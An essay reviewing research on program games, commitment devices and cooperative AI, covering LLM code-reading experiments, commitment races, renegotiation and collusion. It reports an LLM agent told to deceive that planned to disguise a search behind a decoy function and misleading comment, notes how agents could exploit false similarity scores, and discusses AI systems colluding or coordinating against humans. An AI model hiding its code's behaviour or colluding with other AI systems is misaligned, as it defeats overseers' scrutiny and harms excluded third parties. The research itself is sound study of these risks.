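Language models have made code-reading more practical because they can read and write programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well twelve models could predict a program's behaviour. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly for 88% of the programs after the researchers removed comments and replaced revealing class names, and for 84% when they scrambled all the names in the code. Programs that involved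 chance were harder to predict. The test covers only behaviour towards an opponent that always cooperates, whereas a player in a program game has to know how the other program will respond to its own.

In a second experiment, agents running the model Kimi K2 played each other in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains one point for any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses two. Each run had ten stages. In each stage, each agent saw the code its opponent had used in the previous stage, described a strategy in words, and turned it into a Python program. The two programs then played each other, each receiving the other's current code as input.

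Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents simply to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to deceive when it helped. Agents of all three kinds generally did best when paired with a cooperative one. The other two kinds exploited the cooperative agents to an extent the researchers call "moderate". In a simulation where successful types spread through a population, the plain score-maximisers took over in the Coin Game, while both the cooperative and the deceptive type could persist in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

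Much of this did not depend on programs reading each other. The programs used their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less later, as the agents adapted to earlier play. One deceptive agent planned to hide a look-ahead search behind a decoy function called "naive_greedy_move" and a comment describing the program as a slightly improved simple rule. The finished program left out the decoy and ran the search openly, though a more careful deceiver might have followed the plan.

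A third experiment comes closer to program equilibrium. Two agents running DeepSeek-V3 separately wrote programs that were meant to cooperate with similar code. Over ten runs of twenty rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves would almost certainly have defected throughout, because separately written programs would differ somewhere. But the instructions also suggested cooperating at first and falling back on tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Two programs that did only this would cooperate in every round without reading any code.

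Newer models have since read strategies written in plain language. In Glass's game, one player decides whether to split a sum equally with another or keep it all. Each player's strategy is a short document, and a language model reads both documents and works out what the deciding player's strategy requires. Claude Opus 4.6 judged all 81 pairings of nine strategies. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with it on 79 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 78. The top-scoring strategy was to share only with those who would share in return, and the lowest-scoring was always to keep everything.

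This suggests that current models interpret a clearly written conditional promise in much the same way. But Glass's game has no credibility gap, because the model's reading of the document is the player's move. The agents in both studies also disclosed short texts written for the purpose rather than their own weights, and those texts don't show what the model that wrote them would do if it were free to choose again.

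### Whether the code can change before it acts

In a program game, a submitted program stays fixed, but a deployed AI system can change. Its developer may install an update, the system may modify itself or build a successor, and a human operator may override it. Even if a system can rewrite itself so that it will keep a promise, it may also be able to undo that change.

Standard attestation checks the software loaded at launch, so it can miss later changes. *EnclaveX* (2026) measures AI programs while they run. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes checking a model on the same processor that runs it, to remove the gap between checking and use. Still, an owner can switch off the approved program and start another. EnclaveX releases secrets, such as decryption keys, only to programs that pass its checks. In the same way, a key needed to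 make a payment could be released only to the agreed program, so that a replacement could not make the payment. This would be harder to apply to a robot or an army, which an owner can usually direct by other means.

A person may also be able to change what a program does without editing it. Sun and colleagues describe two cars at a junction that inspect each other's programs and follow a shared signal, which tells one to proceed with caution and the other to stop. The first car gets 6 points for obeying and 7 for driving fast. If its owner alters the car so that it misreads "caution" as "fast", the owner gains a point and the program's text stays the same. To rule this out, the other side might have to check the car's inputs and internal state up to the moment it acts.

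Another option is to commit to an action instead of to a program. In the same example, the owner could agree to forfeit more than one point if the car disobeys the signal. The other side then needs to know only whether the car obeyed, not which program was running. This requires a reliable record of what happened and a penalty larger than any possible gain, so it offers little protection against a decisive breach, such as a surprise attack.

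Human operators also make it harder to verify what an AI will do. Clifton expects that overseers may dictate how some AI systems bargain, and he doubts that these overseers will systematically use rational strategies. He also asks whether people can make credible commitments on behalf of a system trained to imitate them. As long as operators can override a system, its promises are no more reliable than the operators' own. Removing the override would make the system's promises more reliable, but operators would lose a way to correct a system with the wrong goals, which is a central concern of Critch and Krueger's agenda. This conflict is less serious for a commitment that covers one payment than for one meant to last for years.

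### Whether a similarity score is enough

One reply to these difficulties is that agents may not need full access to each other. They will often have much less, perhaps knowing only that they run on the same base model, as Duclaux and colleagues note. Oesterheld and colleagues study agents that see a single number measuring how different their policies are.

In their example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player submits a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the difference it perceives is no greater than that threshold. The perceived difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent.

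If both players choose a threshold of 1, the gap is zero, the error never exceeds 1, and both agents always cooperate. Suppose player 1 lowers its threshold by a small amount *x*. Both agents then perceive a difference larger by *x*. Player 1's agent defects with probability 2*x*, because its threshold has fallen by *x* and its reading has risen by *x*. Player 2's agent defects with probability *x*. Player 1 gains 1 point when its own agent defects, for an average gain of 2*x*, and loses 3 points when player 2's agent defects, for an average loss of 3*x*. Player 1 is worse off by *x* on average, so it has no reason to lower its threshold. Raising it doesn't help either, because player 1's agent already always cooperates and the gap only makes player 2's agent defect more.

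Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a single number describing how much the players' policies differ can support essentially the same outcomes as full transparency, given a suitable measure of difference. Their proof uses a measure that is 0 if the other player submits the agreed policy and 1 if it submits anything else. In effect, whoever computes the score checks the policies for the agents. This still leaves a verification problem, because the agents must trust the score. A mediator might supply it, but could have the same opportunities to cheat that Sun and colleagues describe.

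Unlike full transparency, a more natural measure of similarity can save players from having to choose among many possible agreements. If the game is symmetric and certain other conditions hold, the best equilibrium is unique and gives both players equal payoffs. However, neural networks that started from random settings and took turns adapting to each other generally ended up defecting. They partially cooperated when the researchers first trained them to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random policies.

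Language models react to similarity scores without such training. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and a score from 0% to 100% for their similarity to the other player. Without a score, all but the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With one, six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80%, in 70% of trials, and less at higher scores.

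In the threshold example, a player who submits a less cooperative policy changes the score and so provokes the other agent. In the experiment by Kundu and colleagues, the score is fixed before the models choose, so defecting cannot change it. Models that cooperate often reason that a similar agent will probably make the same choice, an argument Hofstadter called superrationality. Kundu and colleagues formalise this by assuming that if one agent changes its strategy, the other makes the same change with some probability *b*. With Clifton's payoffs, an agent that switches from mutual cooperation to defection expects −2*b* instead of −1, so it gains only if *b* is below one half. Many philosophers reject this reasoning because one agent's choice does not cause the other's.

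The models were also bad at judging whether a score was informative. Gemini and Claude responded even to random scores, and Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. When models read each other's reasoning and judged for themselves how similar they were, they consistently gave high ratings and cooperated more reliably. An agent that intended to defect could exploit these tendencies by presenting a false score or imitating the other's style of reasoning.

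## Whether more power to commit reduces conflict or worsens it

If engineers solve the verification problem, each side can rely on what it reads in the other's code, which makes threats credible as well as promises to cooperate. Even the copy-checking program relies on a threat to defect against any program that differs from it.

### How a commitment makes a threat credible

In a game Clifton describes, a threatener decides whether to make a threat, the target decides whether to give in, and if the target refuses, the threatener decides whether to carry out the threat. In his surrogate-goal example, a target that gives in loses 5 to the threatener. If the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. Suppose that both get 0 if the threatener backs down or never makes a threat.

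Once the target has refused, the threatener gets −2 by carrying out the threat and 0 by backing down. Doing the harm can no longer change the target's decision, so a rational threatener backs down. A target that foresees this refuses, so the threat fails. Game theorists call the principle subgame perfection, which requires a strategy to remain the best choice at every later point where the player might have to follow it.

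A commitment device changes the result by removing the threatener's option to back down. If the target can see this before it decides, it gives in, because giving in yields −5 and refusing yields −10. A readable program that carries out the threat unless the other program complies would have this effect.

The target can use the same technology. If its program visibly refuses every demand, the threatener gets −2 by committing to a threat and 0 by leaving the target alone. The result therefore depends on whose commitment is visible first. If both sides commit without seeing the other's commitment, the threatener carries out the threat, and the target gets −10 and the threatener −2.

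With these payoffs, a committed threatener gains on average if the chance that the target gives in is above 2/7, or about 29%, so it doesn't need to be confident that the threat will work. If the chance is one half, the threatener gains 1.5 and the target loses 7.5 on average, and half of threats end in harm that benefits nobody.

Threats can also become credible without such devices. An agent that meets others repeatedly can build a reputation for carrying out its threats. People also punish at their own expense. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other typically refuses an unfair split even though refusing leaves both with nothing. Clifton suggests that AI systems trained among other agents may acquire similar habits. Readable code would make a threat credible even from an agent with no reputation and no such habits.

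### Commitment races

When both sides can make demands, the situation resembles Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve (yield) or drive on (hold firm). Clifton uses these payoffs:

| | Player 2 yields | Player 2 holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 yields** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Player 1 holds firm** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In two of the equilibria, one player yields and the other holds firm, and each player prefers the one where the other yields. In the third, both choose at random. If player 2 holds firm with probability *q*, player 1 expects −*q* from yielding and 1 − 11*q* from holding firm. These are equal when *q* is 0.1, so each player holds firm one time in ten, they crash one time in a hundred, and each gets −0.1 on average.

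A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can do better, because the other driver then has to yield and the committed driver gets 1. Both drivers have a reason to do this first, and if both do it at once, they crash. This is a commitment race, an idea Clifton takes from Daniel Kokotajlo. AI systems or their overseers might likewise rush to commit to carrying out threats unless others meet their demands.

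In a program game, the players submit their programs at the same time, so neither can commit first and each has to guess what the other will submit. Suppose each player can submit either a stubborn program, which holds firm whatever it reads, or a responsive one, which yields to either kind. The stubborn program gets 1 against a responsive program. Two stubborn programs crash every time, even though each can read the other's code perfectly, because neither acts on what it reads. With these payoffs, a player does better by submitting the stubborn program if it is more than 90% sure that the other will submit the responsive one, so if both players are that confident, they both submit stubborn programs and crash.

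DiGiovanni and colleagues give an example with lower stakes, in which two AI assistants arrange a meeting for the people they represent. Each person gets 3 if they meet at their own favourite time, 1 if they meet at the other's favourite or at a neutral time, and 0 if they don't meet. Each side submits a program that always demands that side's favourite time, because it expects the other's program to give way to such a demand, and so they don't meet. Both sides chose the best program given what they believed, but their beliefs were wrong, and neither could revise its program after reading the other's.

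Transparency can reduce conflict or worsen it. Clifton points out that a country that monitors its rival closely will probably notice if the rival tries to build a doomsday device. But a driver has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can't see it happen. In the model in *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995), even slight noise in what the second mover observes removes the first mover's advantage. The second mover already expects a particular move and treats any surprising observation as an error, so the first mover gains nothing by choosing differently. Imperfect verification might therefore discourage some dangerous commitments, but it could also weaken helpful promises.

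Clifton leaves open when transparency makes commitment races better or worse. The answer probably depends on when a commitment becomes visible. If inspectors can see it while the other side is still preparing it, there is time to object or negotiate. If they can see only the finished device, transparency gives the advantage to whoever finishes first.

### Softer commitments and renegotiation

Agents could instead make what Clifton calls careful commitments, which are less extreme than all-or-nothing demands. Each side commits to carrying out its threat only if the other refuses a particular split of the prize. If both commit to the same split, neither carries out its threat. Both should prefer making these commitments to playing Chicken if the split gives each more than it would expect from that game. Clifton suggests measuring that expectation by the equilibrium in which both randomise.

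Many splits may satisfy this condition, so the two sides need a rule for choosing one, and reasonable rules select different splits. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose the value player 1 places on its share of a prize is proportional to the share's size, while the value player 2 places on its share rises with the square root of the size, so that a quarter of the prize is worth half as much to player 2 as the whole. If both get nothing without a deal, the Nash solution gives player 1 about 67% of the prize, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it about 62%. If player 1 insists on the Nash split and player 2 insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky split, their demands add up to about 105% of the prize, so both carry out their threats.

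Clifton calls the mechanism "brittle" for this reason. It can also fail if the two sides use the same rule but estimate the payoffs slightly differently. He suggests committing to a more flexible procedure instead, such as one with alternating offers.

DiGiovanni and colleagues develop a different remedy, in which programs renegotiate before a clash does damage. Each player submits a default program and a rule that specifies an improvement for each bad outcome. When two such programs meet, they compute the outcome of their defaults. If both rules specify the same improvement on that outcome, the programs carry it out. Otherwise, they follow their defaults. In the scheduling example, both rules could replace a clash with the neutral time, so each person gets 1 instead of 0.

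The players might still fail to agree on which improvement to make. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program's rule. If the sets overlap, the programs choose an efficient outcome from the overlap, meaning one where neither player can do better without the other doing worse. The main theorem gives conditions under which both players are willing to accept enough outcomes to guarantee each of them a minimum payoff. Each player's minimum is the lowest payoff that player could get in any efficient outcome of the whole game.

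In Clifton's game of Chicken, the minimum is −1, which is what a player gets by yielding alone. Two players whose stubborn defaults would have given them −10 each would therefore each get at least −1. They don't have to agree on what is fair. The theorem assumes that the players can read each other's code exactly, and that each is certain the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. It also assumes that a player indifferent between accepting more outcomes and fewer will accept more.

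The guarantee compares outcomes for given default programs, but players may choose different defaults if renegotiation makes clashes less harmful. If each side loses only 1 in a clash in Chicken, holding firm is never worse than yielding, and it is better when the other side yields. Both might then hold firm every time and get −1, which is worse than the average of −0.1 they get when they randomise without renegotiation. To avoid this, players would have to keep their defaults as cautious as they would have been without renegotiation.

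### Sharing secrets conditionally

Private information can cause a war even between parties who can make binding promises. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts an example in which country 1 offers country 2 a share of a disputed territory, and they fight if country 2 refuses. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is weak or strong.

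For example, suppose the territory is worth 1 and war costs each side 0.1. Country 2 wins with probability 0.3 if it is weak and 0.7 if it is strong, so it accepts a share of 0.2 if weak but needs 0.6 if strong. If country 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that country 2 is strong, offering 0.2 gives country 1 an average of 0.68, while offering 0.6 gives it 0.4. Country 1 therefore offers 0.2, and country 2 goes to war if it is strong.

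Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors. But the inspectors would also learn which of two sites is its weak point, and country 1 could use that information to launch a sneak attack. A strong country 2 may therefore prefer to fight rather than reveal its weak point.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a commitment device that reveals private information only to a party whose own device will follow an agreed plan. Country 2 would reveal its strength and its weak point only if country 1's device had ruled out the sneak attack. If a player submits any other device, the others punish that player and reveal nothing to it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with such devices, players can reach any efficient outcome in equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least the payoff the others could hold it to without revealing their private information.

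They also give a version in which programs check what other programs do instead of whether their text matches. As in Oesterheld's simulation-based program, each program has a small probability of cooperating without checking the others, which stops the programs from simulating each other forever. This makes them slightly exploitable. If the probability is 1%, a player can gain at most about 2% of the game's highest payoff by switching programs.

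Letting players read a program's code can also reveal the secrets the program is meant to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest placing copies of the AI systems in a secure box, where they can read each other completely and report only what the commitment devices allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes everything inside. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe the framework as an ideal that no current institution or AI system can meet. The players would also still have to agree on one of many efficient outcomes, which could lead to a commitment race.

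### Cooperation at the expense of others

Parties that cooperate successfully can also harm third parties, as when two firms keep their prices high at their customers' expense. Dafoe and colleagues list exclusion and collusion among the possible downsides of cooperative AI. Critch and Krueger warn in ARCHES that AI systems may learn to coordinate with each other before they can coordinate with humans. Readable code could contribute to this problem, since a program that cooperates only with agents whose code it can check would not cooperate with a person.

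Duclaux and colleagues studied how much agents need to know about each other to collude. In their model of partial transparency, a program receives a probability for each of eight programs its opponent might be, rather than the opponent's code. Programs that resemble the real opponent get higher probabilities. One version of the model counts two programs as similar if they act alike against most of the eight, and the other counts them as similar if their code has a similar structure.

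The researchers measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes, from 0% to 100%. They also varied the programs' caution. A program with a caution of 0.8 cooperates only if it assigns at least 80% probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with if it knew the opponent's identity.

The programs played a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays each player 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. A lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator −1. For 101 levels of transparency and nine levels of caution, Duclaux and colleagues computed all the equilibria, then repeated their simulations of populations in which successful programs spread. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium:

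| Caution | Information about behaviour | Information about code structure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 7% |
| 0.6 | 29% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 44% | 37% |
| 0.8 | 48% | 57% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 79% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |

At or above these thresholds, every simulated population ended up fully cooperating. Below them, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled and both players cooperated in about a fifth of encounters. The change was abrupt. With information about behaviour and a caution of 0.8, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at 47% transparency, but every population fully cooperated at 48%. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency, as it does with fully readable code.

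The type of information players have about each other's programs matters as well as the amount. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, the outcomes of pure-strategy equilibria are the same as in the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means mutual defection. For example, knowing that two agents come from the same company won't support cooperation if that company could have built either a cooperator or a defector.

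The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs and on an unsolved question about the length of certain proofs. The figures above assume one answer. If the other answer is correct, populations still reach full cooperation at high transparency, but cautious programs can also cooperate in some ranges of low transparency, so there is no single threshold. The results suggest that designers who rely on AI systems to oversee each other should control what those systems can learn about one another.

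### Whether the benefits outweigh the harms

Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that some of the capabilities that help agents cooperate also help them coerce. They still hypothesize that broad improvements in cooperative competence will be beneficial. They argue in part that gains in coercive power tend to cancel out when all sides have them, while everyone can share the gains from cooperation.

The threat game and Chicken only partly support this argument. If only one side can commit, it can take 5 from the other in the threat game or force the other to yield in Chicken. Giving both sides the same power can remove this advantage, but it doesn't remove the risk that both commit at once and lose a combined 12 in the threat game or 20 in Chicken. Equal power to commit can therefore leave neither side with an advantage and still increase the damage. Coercive gains also don't cancel out for the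 victims of collusion, who may have no commitment devices.

Dafoe and colleagues also suggest, more convincingly, that multilateral commitments, which require the consent of several parties, favour cooperation more than unilateral ones do. No target would consent to a device that makes threats against it credible, but both drivers in Chicken would sign an agreement to yield. Human law draws a similar distinction. Clifton notes that enforceable contracts seem to have made large gains from trade possible, but that the law typically doesn't let people ask to be locked up if they fail to carry out a threat. The success of contracts is therefore evidence that a selective power to commit is beneficial, but it is little evidence about an unlimited one.

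Requiring consent has limits, however. A cartel agreement is multilateral, but the customers it affects haven't consented to it. A party may also consent only because the other has already made a credible threat. A system that accepts any program can't easily separate unilateral commitments from multilateral ones, since unilateral conditional promises can together work like a multilateral agreement. The system would also run a stubborn program as reliably as it runs those promises.

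The 2025 Cooperative AI Foundation report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond, Clifton and many others, treats the power to commit as dual-use because it can support threats as well as cooperation. This view fits the games better than a presumption that the power to commit is generally beneficial. Whether a commitment device helps depends on what it can enforce, who has access to it, and whether the parties can still renegotiate when their commitments clash.

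Research on commitment raises the same concern. Clifton warns that understanding credible commitment better could make threats more common and more effective, and he cites the argument that naive use of formal models did harm in Cold War strategy. This is a reason to work on ways to contain conflicts before making it easier for AI systems to make binding commitments.
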